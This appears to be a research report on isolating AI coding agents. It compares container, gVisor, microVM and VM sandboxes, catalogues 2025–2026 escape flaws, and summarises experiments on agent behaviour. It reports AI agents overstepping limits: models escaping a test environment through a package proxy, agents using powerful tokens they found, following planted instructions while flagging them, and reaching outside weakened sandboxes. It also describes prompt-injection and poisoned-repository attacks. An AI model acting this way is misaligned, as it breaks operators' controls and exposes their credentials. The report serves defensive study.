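In both kinds, when a folder is shared, the guest's kernel forwards file operations to a server on the host, which opens the real file. Firecracker's developers removed support for one such sharing method, but desktop products rely on shared folders because their users want to see the agent's edits immediately. With a shared folder, more host code processes requests from the guest, and the agent can reach every file in the folder without an exploit.

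| Design | What an attacker with root inside still has to defeat | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host kernel's own checks, including any seccomp filter | The host's kernel, mounted folders, processor side channels |
| gVisor | The Sentry, then the host's kernel through a short list of calls | The Gofer, part of the host's kernel, mounted folders, processor side channels |
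| Firecracker-style microVM | KVM, or a virtual device and then the monitor's confinement | KVM, the monitor and its few devices, any shared folder, processor side channels |
| Full VM | KVM, or one of many virtual devices and then any confinement the operator has added | KVM, a larger monitor, any shared folder, processor side channels |

Processor side channels are leaks through hardware that several programs share, such as the memory cache. None of the four designs removes them.

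gVisor cautions against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system safer by itself. Some device code in the host's kernel is more complicated than a simple system call, and many monitors run without confinement of their own. The project has an interest in saying so, but the point is sound. gVisor can itself use virtualization hardware to intercept system calls, and it imitates no devices at all. The jailer answers the complaint about unconfined monitors for Firecracker, but a poorly configured full virtual machine may have nothing similar.

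### Bhardwaj's case for microVMs

In a July 2026 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Bhardwaj argued for microVMs largely by ruling out the alternatives. Running the agent's commands directly on the host is fastest but gives no protection. Containers hide resources and limit memory and processor use, but the agent can still reach the host's kernel. With gVisor, an attacker must combine two exploits, but Bhardwaj expects AI models to get better at finding and chaining flaws. In a microVM, the agent can become root and even take over the microVM's kernel while the host remains protected.

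Bhardwaj accepts that attackers have escaped from virtual machines before and expects more escapes as models improve. Virtual machines also have other drawbacks. Exits to the hypervisor slow the guest down, the host relies on the guest to return unused memory, and graphics processors are difficult to share. Bhardwaj still prefers the stronger boundary because "system tricks can cover performance issues, but they cannot hide security breaches".

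In the talk, Bhardwaj also describes watching teams try containers, gVisor and compartments inside a JavaScript engine, and then find that their agents needed a complete Linux machine. Bhardwaj advises startups to use microVMs from the start.

Escaping from a well-confined microVM can take two exploits, as it can with gVisor, so counting the steps doesn't show which design is harder to defeat. The stronger argument against gVisor is about features. With seccomp and gVisor, offering more features means more exposure, while in a microVM, as Agache and colleagues point out, the guest's kernel can offer every feature without changing the threat model. This matters a great deal for a coding agent, whose next task may need almost any feature.

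Bhardwaj presented no measurements or comparative tests. The speaker worked on crosvm, the Google virtual machine monitor from which Amazon developed Firecracker, and built Arrakis, an open-source agent sandbox. This long experience with microVMs makes the technical account more credible, but it may also have influenced the recommendation.

The Chinese technology company Tencent reached the opposite conclusion for the sandboxes in which it trains agents. In an account published by gVisor (2026), Tencent says that microVMs must run on bare-metal hosts, which are physical servers with no virtualization layer. gVisor can run inside ordinary rented virtual machines, which costs much less, and it works with existing container tools.

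Hardware-isolated containers can run inside rented virtual machines, as *ParaCell* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes, but every VM exit then also has to pass through the cloud provider's hypervisor, which slows the containers considerably. Running gVisor in a rented virtual machine also provides a hardware boundary, but it surrounds the whole group of sandboxes instead of separating them from each other.

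A microVM also can't secure the services its operator connects to it. About two weeks after the talk, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. The Stack reports that, according to OpenAI, the models exploited a flaw in an internal package proxy that the sandboxes were allowed to contact. The failure was on the north boundary, and a stronger hypervisor would not have prevented it.

### Policy-based sandboxes and threat models

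A microVM is harder to compare with a policy-based sandbox such as Seatbelt. Prasakis leaves that comparison to future research because it needs a threat model (a statement of what the attacker can do and what needs protection).

Whether Seatbelt or a virtual machine better protects the developer's laptop depends on the attack. A working exploit for the macOS kernel would defeat Seatbelt, because that kernel enforces Seatbelt's policy, while an agent in a Linux virtual machine has no direct access to that kernel. If the attacker has only planted instructions in a web page and wants the password file in the project folder, a virtual machine that shares the folder and allows unrestricted network access would let the agent read the file and send it out. A Seatbelt policy that denies access to the file and restricts the network would stop this attack.

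Prasakis designed the SideKernel sandbox to contain a hostile agent that has full privileges inside it. A separate kernel makes sense under that assumption, because any restriction inside the sandbox might fail. Similarly, Docker's agent sandboxes let the agent use administrative rights inside its virtual machine, and Docker relies on the hypervisor to contain it. The rules about which folders and network destinations the agent can reach then have to be enforced from outside the virtual machine.

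### Docker on macOS and Windows

Linux containers need a Linux kernel, but macOS and Windows use different kernels. Docker Desktop, the version of Docker for personal computers, therefore starts a Linux virtual machine and runs all Linux containers inside it. On a Mac it can use Apple's virtualization framework, and on Windows it uses either Hyper-V or WSL 2, Microsoft's system for running Linux. Docker Desktop for Linux also uses a virtual machine, but when Docker Engine is installed directly on a Linux server, containers share that server's kernel.

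This is why the same tool can fit two descriptions. Prasakis classifies Yolobox, AIO and OpenSandbox as shared-kernel sandboxes. On a Mac, however, they run only inside a Linux virtual machine that another product supplies, so the containers share a kernel with one another but not with the Mac.

If an agent escapes from its container through a Linux kernel flaw, it reaches the virtual machine, not the laptop's operating system. This makes the container safer than the same container on a Linux server. But the virtual machine also holds the developer's other containers and the Docker engine that controls them. According to Docker's *Platform FAQs*, a container started with extra privileges can reach the engine and the inside of the virtual machine without an exploit. An optional feature, Enhanced Container Isolation, confines even these containers by giving each its own user namespace, so root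 inside the container isn't root in the virtual machine.

The virtual machine doesn't protect files that the developer shares. A file server on the host opens them with the developer's permissions, so root in a container can read any file in a mounted folder that the developer can read, but not files reserved for the Mac's administrator. Mounting the whole home directory would expose the cloud credentials. Docker says that Enhanced Container Isolation doesn't restrict mounts of host files either. An agent that took over the virtual machine could probably also request folders that Docker's settings make available for sharing, even if only the project folder was mounted in its own container.

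Docker Desktop also has no built-in way to limit a container's internet access, apart from an enterprise feature for "air-gapped" containers. Docker otherwise suggests a firewall on the host. On Windows and macOS, all outgoing container traffic passes through one Docker process, so the firewall has only one program to control. File access can be harder to monitor. Docker notes that in some configurations, including WSL 2, security software on the host can't detect which host files a container opens.

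Docker's separate agent sandboxes give each agent its own virtual machine and Docker engine, so escaping from a container inside one doesn't expose another agent's containers. The isolation still has small gaps. For example, an agent can write text to the host's clipboard, so Docker advises checking the contents before pasting them.

### Confidential VMs

A confidential VM also protects the workload from its host. Song and colleagues explain that anyone who controls the host's kernel can inspect an ordinary container's memory, including credentials and user input. The host can read an ordinary virtual machine's memory too, because it controls the second page table.

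A confidential VM keeps the host from reading the guest's memory. With technologies such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the processor encrypts that memory and also protects the guest's registers, which hold the values a program is working on. However, the host still loads the guest's firmware and kernel and could substitute altered versions. The guest's owner should therefore check an attestation, a signed record of what the machine loaded, before releasing any secrets to the guest.

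Reshetova and Bilbao explain in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that even with hardware-level isolation, the host can stop the guest or deny it memory and processor time. The host also carries the guest's disk and network traffic, so the guest has to encrypt that data separately. A hostile host can supply a false time or poor random numbers, and side channels remain a danger.

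When developers proposed these assumptions for the Linux kernel, one participant on the kernel developers' mailing list called them "a very funny threat model" and asked how realistic they were when a hypervisor has so many ways to interfere. Another replied that early versions had been easy to defeat, but that TDX and SEV-SNP give the hypervisor far fewer ways to interfere.

A hospital that rents cloud servers could use a confidential VM to protect patient records from the cloud company's staff and from an intruder who has taken over the host. The VM would not restrain the agent, which reads the records unencrypted and can send them wherever the network allows if it follows a planted instruction. The model's provider would usually receive what the agent reads as well, so the hospital would have to protect the model in the same way or trust that provider.

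### A separate physical machine

Side channels are one reason to stop sharing hardware. gVisor's developers don't claim that it prevents them, because it intercepts system calls and page faults but otherwise lets a program use the processor freely. Agache and colleagues write that no single layer can stop all such attacks on existing processors. Amazon therefore combines several defenses on its Firecracker servers, such as preventing two programs from running on the same processor core at once and turning off the merging of identical memory pages.

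These defenses lower the risk, but an operator who can't accept the remaining risk can give each customer a separate machine. Cloud providers rent out bare-metal servers for this purpose. Separate machines make most sense when customers may be hostile and a leak between them would be very serious. They may also suit tests of a model's hacking ability, where the operator has reason to doubt that a hypervisor will contain the model. A developer fixing a login test has much less to gain, since no hostile customer shares the laptop and an attacker would have easier ways to steal the credentials.

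A separate machine also needs network limits. After the OpenAI breakout, Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that high-security tests normally use a hardware data diode, which lets data pass in only one direction. Keirstead also argued that the agents did not need a package proxy, since someone outside could have placed the requested software in a read-only location. An agent behind a data diode couldn't exchange messages with a model on a provider's servers, so the model would have to run behind the diode too.

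## Security flaws on record in containers and virtual machines

In theory a virtual machine is harder to escape than a container. The public record of flaws from 2025 and 2026 supports this, although 2026 was a bad year for both. Researchers and maintainers publish flaws in a shared catalog under CVE numbers, usually noting who can exploit each flaw and which version fixes it.

### Flaws in the software that starts containers

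runc, the program that starts Docker's containers, had three high-severity flaws that Sarai's *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (2025) announced in November 2025. In two of them (CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52565), an attacker interferes with a container's setup so that runc gives it write access to a file that controls the host's kernel. In the third (CVE-2025-52881), runc itself writes to the wrong control file, which can also turn off the security labels that would have limited the damage. By that stage of the setup runc has already detached the host's directory tree, so the attacker cannot simply mount the host's files. But some of the kernel's control files are powerful enough to give full control of the host anyway.

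To exploit any of the three flaws, an attacker has to influence how a container starts, through its mounts or its image (the packaged files it starts from). An agent in a running container that cannot start another would therefore have difficulty exploiting them. But coding agents often edit Dockerfiles, the recipes Docker uses to build images, and Sarai warns that a Dockerfile can carry the attack. Running the container in a user namespace, so that its root account has no power over the host, blocks the first two flaws. Running runc itself without root privileges blocks most of the third. Sarai notified vendors on October 16 and released the fixes on November 5.

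A simpler flaw, CVE-2025-23266, affected the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets containers use graphics processors. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, scores it 9.0 out of 10 for severity and traces it to hooks that run with elevated permissions while a container starts. A malicious image could use these hooks to gain root access to the host. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) dates the flaw to May 17, 2025 and lists version 1.17.8 as the fix. The public CVE entry appeared on July 17, so the fix took up to two months if the May date marks the original report.

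Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, says versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in one optional mode. It also says similar container escapes gave its researchers access to customer data at two cloud services, Replicate and DigitalOcean. An agent fixing login tests does not need a graphics processor, so its operator could have avoided this flaw by not installing the toolkit.

### Flaws in the shared kernel

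At least three Linux kernel flaws published in 2026 have a documented container escape. Each lets ordinary code in a container gain root access on the host, but they differ in what the attacker needs first.

CVE-2026-23111 was caused by one stray character in the kernel's packet-filtering code. Maintainers fixed it on February 5, and according to The Hacker News (2026), two security firms published working exploits, in April and June. The exploits work only where unprivileged users can create user namespaces. Advice about this feature is confusing because running a container in a user namespace reduces the risk from the runc flaws, but letting code inside the container create new namespaces exposes more of the kernel.

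Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) needed no such setting. University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) explains that it let any local user change four bytes at a time in the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copies of files. Containers on one host share that cache, so a change made from inside one can alter a program that a more privileged process later runs. Im's *Copy Fail* (2026) demonstrated this route from a container to root on a Kubernetes server. According to Antiy's *A New Paradigm for Vulnerability Analysis in Human-AI Collaboration*, the flaw was reported to the kernel's security team on March 23, and the main version of Linux had a fix on April 1. ManoIT (2026), which runs Kubernetes clusters, reported that updates from Linux distributions were still arriving in the second week of May, after the flaw had become public.

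GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) is the hardest of the three to mitigate. It had been in the kernel since 2011, and Cozystack's *CVE-2026-43499 (GhostLock)* (2026) notes that an attacker needs neither special privileges nor user namespaces. A seccomp filter is little help because attackers reach the flaw through futex, a call that programs constantly use to coordinate their threads. Solar Designer (2026) therefore sees "no good mitigation" in *Re*, a post to a security mailing list. Nebula Security, which found the flaw, partly disagrees. Its reply on the same list, Vega Agent's *Re* (2026), says that a kernel build option that randomizes memory positions would hold the exploit's best possible success rate below 2%, and that this would be good enough for an ordinary computer or server. Maintainers had fixed GhostLock in April, and the exploit code came out on July 7, so anyone who had installed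 the spring updates was already safe.

A virtual machine changes what an attacker gains from this kind of flaw but doesn't prevent it. *Dirty Frag* describes a sandbox vendor's test of an exploit for a related kernel flaw in a container and in a Firecracker microVM. The exploit started with more privileges in the microVM, but the page cache it corrupted belonged to the guest's kernel, and the host was unaffected. The vendor sells this kind of isolation and tested only one exploit, but the result is what one would expect from the design.

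### Escapes from virtual machines

KVM had several flaws in 2026 that threatened the boundary between guest and host. Engineers at Amazon reported the first on March 4. Red Hat's Sandipan Roy (2026) writes in *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free* that a guest could crash the host or corrupt its kernel's memory, which could be a step toward an escape. KVM's developers posted final patches within two days, and the flaw became public on March 29.

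Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, published three KVM escapes in a year. The best documented is Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), a flaw that had been in the code for about 16 years. Kim (2026) explains in *Januscape* that the attack works from inside the guest alone, on both Intel and AMD processors, and corrupts memory that the host's kernel relies on. Kim's released attack code only crashes the host, but a full version had already succeeded in a Google contest. The fix added one line of code, according to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*. It entered the main version of Linux on June 19, according to SecPod, and the flaw became public on July 6. On July 11, the fix was still pending for every Ubuntu release listed in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026).

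A later flaw, Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561), affected KVM from July 2020 until July 2026. In *Zapscape*, Kim reports running commands as root on the host, which would expose every other guest on the machine. Kim tested the exploit on an emulated AMD processor, not in a live cloud, and says that adapting it "is not a difficult task". On Intel processors, the exploit works only in some configurations.

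Januscape and Zapscape both require root inside the guest, but that does little to protect agent sandboxes, because a main attraction of a microVM is that the agent can safely have root. The more important requirement is that the host allow nested virtualization, which means running virtual machines inside a virtual machine. Both flaws, like Amazon's, are in the KVM code that handles it. (Amazon's flaw also affected hosts configured to use an older method of managing guest memory.) Operators can remove the exposure to Januscape and Zapscape by turning nesting off. Few coding tasks need nesting, though an agent testing a phone app in an emulator might.

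Neither escape depends on QEMU or any other virtual machine monitor, so Firecracker's small, confined monitor wouldn't stop them. An operator would have to rely on disabling nested virtualization for the guest.

### Side channels and physical attacks

VMScape (CVE-2025-40300), which researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, crosses the same boundary without taking over the host. A guest influences the processor's branch predictor, the circuit that guesses which instructions come next, and this makes QEMU leak its memory on the host. On one generation of AMD processors the leak ran at about 32 bytes per second, which is slow, but a cryptographic key may be only 32 bytes long. The attack needs a guest on an affected AMD or Intel processor. When the flaw became public, Linux received a fix that clears the predictor before control returns to a monitor such as QEMU.

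Two attacks disclosed that autumn used physical access to a server to defeat protections for confidential VMs. In Battering RAM, researchers placed a device costing about $50 between a server's processor and its memory, and defeated the memory encryption of both Intel and AMD. TEE.fail, from another team, was a similar attack on newer DDR5 memory that used less than $1,000 of equipment. It recovered Intel keys that sign attestations, so an attacker could pass off a compromised machine as genuine.

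These attacks require physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD don't claim that their products resist them. No ordinary software update is coming. An agent can't use these attacks to escape its isolation, so most operators can ignore them. But they matter to a hospital that rents a confidential VM because it distrusts the cloud company's staff, some of whom can touch the hardware.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What the attacker reaches | Time to a fix |
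|---|---|---|---|
| Three runc flaws | Influence over a new container's mounts or image | Root on the host | 20 days from vendor notice to release |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | A malicious image on a host with the toolkit | Root on the host | Up to two months |
| CVE-2026-23111 | Code in a container that can create user namespaces | Root on the host | Fixed about two months before the first public exploit |
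| Copy Fail | Code in a container | Root on the host | Nine days in Linux itself; over a month in some distributions |
| GhostLock | Code in a container and a predictable memory layout | Root on the host | Fixed in April, exploit public in July |
| Amazon's KVM report | A guest with nesting, or a host using older memory management | A host crash or corrupted kernel memory | Two days to final patches, 25 to publication |
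| Januscape | Root in a guest with nesting | The host's kernel | Fixed 17 days before publication; Ubuntu later |
| Zapscape | Root in a guest with nesting | The host's kernel and other guests | Fixed in July 2026 |
| VMScape | A guest on an affected processor | Part of the monitor's memory | Fixed on publication |
| Battering RAM, TEE.fail | Physical access to the server | Encrypted memory or attestation keys | None planned |

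### What Google pays for an escape

Google runs two reward programs that put a rough price on these exploits. One of them, kernelCTF, pays for attacks on the Linux kernel. Under its rules, an exploit against the latest long-term version earns $21,337, plus $10,000 if it works at least 90% of the time, $20,000 if it works without user namespaces and $20,000 if the flaw was previously unknown, for a total of $71,337. The same exploit can earn another $21,000 on the system that Google uses for its container servers, which brings the total to $92,337. *15-Year-Old Linux Vulnerability 'GhostLock' Earns Researchers $92k From Google* (Arghire) reports that Nebula Security received exactly that amount for GhostLock, so these rates seem to have been current in 2026. Exploits that also defeat Google's experimental defenses can earn more. At the program's launch, Google (2023) put the maximum at $133,337.

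kvmCTF pays $250,000 for a full escape from a KVM virtual machine, according to Google (2024), and $20,000 for merely crashing the host. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports the top reward for Januscape. A virtual machine escape is thus worth about 2.7 times what GhostLock earned.

I would not be right to read that ratio as a ratio of difficulty.

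Google sets both prices, and since it rents out virtual machines, it has a business reason to pay well for escapes from them. The number of successful attempts is better evidence than the prices. Google launched kernelCTF after an earlier program had brought in 42 kernel exploits. Dark Reading's *Google Opens $250K Bug Bounty Contest for VM Hypervisor* reported in 2024 that kvmCTF had received no submissions when it opened. In 2026, the vendor behind the *Dirty Frag* test wrote that only one guest-to-host escape had ever been shown publicly. However, kvmCTF excludes flaws that start in QEMU, a part of the boundary that attackers have often targeted.

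### Why the number of flaws is a poor guide

The number of kernel flaws is a poor measure of risk. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026060354* (2026) lists 205 flaws in a single SUSE kernel update, but rates 80% of them low severity and only 2% high. When asked whether people should give up tracking serious kernel flaws, Solar Designer replied that what matters is proof, or at least an expectation, that somebody can exploit them. Severity scores aren't a reliable guide to how serious a flaw is either. Three other recent futex flaws have the same score as GhostLock, but Solar Designer doesn't know whether they are as bad. For Januscape, Arnold found published scores ranging from 7.8 to 9.3.

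The number of recorded flaws also depends on what each project regards as a flaw. Sarai found mistakes like runc's in two other container programs, crun and youki, whose developers prepared patches. LXC, another container system, appeared to have similar bugs, but its developers' policy is to consider containers without user namespaces insecure, so they don't treat escapes from them as security issues.

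Default settings and how closely researchers have looked also distort the comparison. A KVM flaw that requires nesting counts the same in a catalog whether one cloud in a hundred allows nesting or all of them do. Januscape went unnoticed for 16 years, and then one researcher published three KVM escapes in a year, which suggests that KVM's earlier record was short partly because few people had looked. Code size also affects the number of flaws on record, but that difference reflects a real advantage for the operator of a small hypervisor, because less code usually means fewer flaws.

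UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* has nine entries from May to July 2026. Eight concern ways to become root through the kernel, and one, Januscape, is an escape from KVM. The university lists two of the nine, Copy Fail and a kernel flaw called Bad Epoll, as actively exploited. Eight to one is not the ratio of container escapes to VM escapes, because not every root flaw works from inside a container and the list omits GhostLock. The imbalance is still in the same direction as in the contest results.

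### AI-driven discovery and patching

AI helped find several of the kernel flaws. Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found Copy Fail with AI-assisted analysis, and one of the futex flaws that Solar Designer mentions was found in a bug hunt with Claude Code. *Security News This Week* (2026), a WIRED article, credited AI with finding a Linux root flaw that everyone had missed for 15 years, a description that fits GhostLock.

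The most detailed account is STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026), whose author used AI to find a flaw in the kernel's network scheduler and prioritized finishing the exploit quickly over understanding every part of it. Optimization cut the time needed to trigger the flaw from over 15 minutes to about five seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*. The author had prepared the exploit for a contest but drew the eighth slot among 11 entrants. The category closed after three had won, which suggests that working kernel exploits were not scarce.

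There is less evidence that language models are finding flaws in hypervisors. Amazon's engineers found their KVM flaw by fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program large amounts of unusual input, and Kim did not credit a model in the announcements. Models will probably find flaws in KVM too, since it is part of the same kernel and the same tools can read its code. Vega Agent expects language models to expose kinds of flaw that fuzzing misses, and notes that a standard Linux memory checker can't detect the kind behind GhostLock. Kim also expects more KVM flaws.

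It is hard to prove whether AI has raised the underlying rate of discovery, because nobody knows how many flaws researchers would have found without it. The strain on maintainers is easier to see. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for reports of flaws in open-source software since 2012, stopped taking submissions in 2026. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, its organizers said they did so because AI was changing the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them.

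A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI helps them turn that knowledge into an exploit faster, so it is more dangerous for an operator to delay installing the fix. Rebuilding a container's image doesn't fix a kernel flaw, because the container uses the host's kernel. Fixing a KVM flaw also requires updating the host, usually with a restart, so the operator needs a way to move or stop running agents at short notice. When no update exists yet, as on Ubuntu in the days after Januscape became public, the operator can turn off the feature the exploit needs, provided the agents can work without it.

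## Controlled tests of how agents treat secrets and limits

An agent that can already reach a secret can cause harm without exploiting a kernel flaw. Several researchers have placed a credential or a forbidden service where an agent could use it and counted how often it did. The rates range from zero to 100%, depending on the model, the task and where the instruction came from.

### A rules file at four boundaries

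Many developers write security rules in a file that the agent reads when it starts work. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code. Only about 4–16% of the security rules Yan extracted matched a built-in control, depending on how close a match Yan required. The rest work only if the model follows them.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested what a rules file achieves. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (an open-source harness, here with a DeepSeek model) worked on small web applications that Dhuri had built. Each agent ran as a low-privilege user in a container that could reach only the model's provider and a mock service, which logged every request. Dhuri turned off the permission prompts to measure the effect of the file alone. He ran the tasks in three versions: with no rules file, with a one-page rules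 file, and with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rule.

Three of the agents also faced four boundaries. (Gemini CLI missed this part because Dhuri's prepaid credit ran out.)

- A service refuses the agent's request, and the documentation describes an older route, marked "do not use", that would finish the job.
- The agent's own token doesn't work. A more powerful one lies in a file the task doesn't need, and the documentation describes a destructive administrative command.
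- Text in the project tells the agent to send its token to another address.
- A file recommends an invented software package for a job that the standard tools can do.

For these tests, the rules file included one extra rule about the boundary being tested. In some runs, a gate in front of the mock service blocked forbidden requests and logged them. The gate was a simple filter that did not use a language model.

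| Boundary | No file, behind the gate: runs with an attempt | Rules file, behind the gate: runs with an attempt | Neutral file, no gate: runs that crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused service | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Destructive command | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Planted instruction | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Planted package | 0 of 15 (no gate) | 0 of 15 (no gate) | 1 of 15 |

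Without a gate, agents given the neutral file crossed the limit in 4 of 60 runs, two by Codex CLI and two by OpenCode. With the gate, agents tried to cross it in 5 of 90 runs, all by OpenCode, and the gate blocked every request. Claude Code never crossed the limit or tried to.

The experiment can't show whether a rules file makes agents less likely to cross a boundary, because its most important comparison is missing. Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file versions both with and without the gate, but the run script launched them only with the gate. Dhuri found the error on November 12, more than two weeks after the run, while reading the gate's logs. Dhuri acknowledges the limitation and has published the scripts and logs.

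As a side result, in all 5 runs without a rules file and 4 of 5 with the neutral file, OpenCode used the powerful token it had found. The gate did not prevent this in the runs without a rules file, because it blocked only the destructive route and OpenCode sent the token elsewhere. The rules file told agents never to use a credential they had not been given for the task. With that file, no found token reached the service. In one of those 5 runs, OpenCode sent an administrator's token to the destructive route, but the gate blocked the request.

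If the file had no effect, a split at least as lopsided as five runs against one would still occur about one time in 21. Dhuri measured many things, so one such result is weak evidence, but it suggests that a clear rule can change an agent's behavior. One attempt in five is still far too many when the credential is real, and withholding the token from the agent prevents its use entirely.

Dhuri's test harness also accidentally exposed API keys from four companies to every agent by passing them as environment variables. One OpenCode run listed its environment and printed all four keys, which sent them to the model's provider with the rest of the transcript. No agent used another company's key.

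The rules file also lowered Codex CLI's score on a set of hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex had taken a rule about repeated requests and applied it to functions that the task never mentioned. Dhuri accepts that this was a defensible reading of a badly worded rule.

### Poisoned repositories

A larger experiment shows how much the task matters. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid malicious code in 20 real open-source projects and placed a secret in the agent's container. They ran 1,920 trials of Codex with GPT-5.4, varying the task, the wording of the request and the standing instructions. They counted an attack as successful if the secret reached a mock server.

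| Task | Runs in which the secret leaked |
|---|---|
| Run the test suite | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Running a test suite executes whatever the test files contain, and an agent has little reason to read them first. Once the malicious code starts, the model's judgment no longer matters, because an ordinary process reads the secret and sends it out. The secret was inside the container, and code running there could connect to the attacker's server, so the leak required no technical failure of the container. Asking an agent to fix failing login tests combines the safest and most dangerous tasks in the table.

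Adding explicit security rules made the agent warn the user more often but did not significantly reduce the leaks. The warning often came after the code had run. In Dhuri's tests, OpenCode similarly sometimes noticed an attack but did not resist it. It pointed out the planted instruction in 13 of 15 runs and tried to contact the planted address in 5, so it did both in at least 3. In one of these, it reported that the step was questionable and that it had complied because the address was on the local machine.

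Very short, vague requests cut the odds of a leak by about 29%. Zhu and colleagues give two explanations that are hard to reconcile. One is that the agent did less work and never reached the malicious code, and the other is that it explored more and noticed the code. This evidence doesn't justify writing vague prompts as a security measure.

All of these runs contained an attack, so 45.5% is the risk of running tests only in a poisoned project. The figure also comes from a single harness and model. In smaller comparisons with OpenCode and Claude Code, the overall rates differed considerably, but running the tests was always the riskiest task.

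### A malicious prompt from a colleague

In Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise, the user gave Claude a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out the machine's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 tries. Every try used the same prompt, so the result measures how reliably that prompt worked and is weak evidence about phishing in general.

The model-level defenses could not detect the theft because it matched the user's request. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. A model could learn to be warier of any request to upload credentials, but developers sometimes have good reasons to move a key, and the model cannot reliably distinguish those requests from theft.

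After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in the company's chat system, and somebody pointed out that some internal agents read those channels and might act on it. The team added a unique marker to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Injection rates in newer models

Models resist injected instructions much better when the text comes from a web page or a file. The rates below come from Anthropic and from coverage by VentureBeat, The Decoder and Digital Applied (2026) of its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.

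| Model | Setting | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan's agent benchmark | About 0.1% on one attempt, 5–6% after 100 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 5.5% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
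| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

Only rows with the same setting are comparable. In both such pairs, the newer model did several times better or close to it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the document. Without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products, it also refused malicious requests least often of the models tested. This combination is worrying for phishing, where the malicious request comes from the user.

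For Opus 4.7, each new attempt may be about as likely to succeed as the last. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed 9.5% of the time. The reported 5–6% fits a rate nearer 0.06%, which also rounds to 0.1%. The graphical-interface result for Opus 4.6 looks different. At an independent 17.8% per attempt, almost every attack would succeed within 200 tries, yet about a fifth still failed. Some scenarios seem to be much harder to attack than others, however often the attacker tries.

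Claude Code's auto mode checks whether an action fits the user's intent. Anthropic reports that it catches about 83% of overeager actions, but because it relies on the user's intent, it has the same weakness as the other model-level defenses when the user has been tricked.

### Agents in weakened sandboxes

The tests described so far put the secret inside the agent's environment, but O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, put it just outside. They gave Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes they had deliberately weakened, with something beyond the boundary that would help complete them.

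A Chinese news report, 杨's *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (2026), describes the test setup. The 26 sandboxes included Linux namespaces, Docker and gVisor containers, and virtual machines, all inside a hardened outer sandbox. More than 1,700 scenarios offered files, credentials or a simulated internet service. Some prompts stressed urgency or encouraged the model to search, but none told or permitted it to leave the sandbox. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses in its products.

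Newer models (the Claude 5.5 family and Mythos 5.2) reached or tried to reach outside in 21–32% of scenarios. They used what they found without a reasonable justification in 0.6–1.6%, compared with 25.8% for the older Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic isn't sure what caused the improvement, though it suspects training on boundaries helped.

A rate of about a quarter is high for models that mostly behave well once outside the boundary. Operators can't rely on an agent to leave a weak point alone, and the virtual machines in the test show that even the strongest kind of boundary can have a flaw. A separate 2026 benchmark found that frontier models could escape from containers with common misconfigurations.

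In Siren, written instructions cut how often the model reached outside its sandbox by 68–96%. They told the model what kind of sandbox it was in, what the limits were, and to stop and report when it lacked access. A clear rule helped because the model itself was choosing whether to go through the gap. The damage in the poisoned repositories came from the attacker's code, which instructions to the model don't control.

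Combining these instructions with auto mode and a tool for reporting weak points reduced unjustified use to zero for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that the rates don't apply to real use and that these measures don't replace configuring and patching the sandbox.

### Small samples and thousands of sessions

In Dhuri's package test, none of the 30 runs with no file or the rules file added the planted package, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be nearly 10%. If it were 9.5%, each run would have a 90.5% chance of not adding the package, and the chance of 30 such runs in a row would be 0.905^30, or about 5%.

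A handy approximation for the upper limit is three divided by the number of clean runs.

| Result with no failures | Highest true rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 runs (Claude Code with the neutral file and no gate) | About 14% |
| 30 runs (planted package, no file or rules file) | About 10% |
| 129 scenarios (browser attacks on Opus 5, as The Decoder reports) | About 2.3% |
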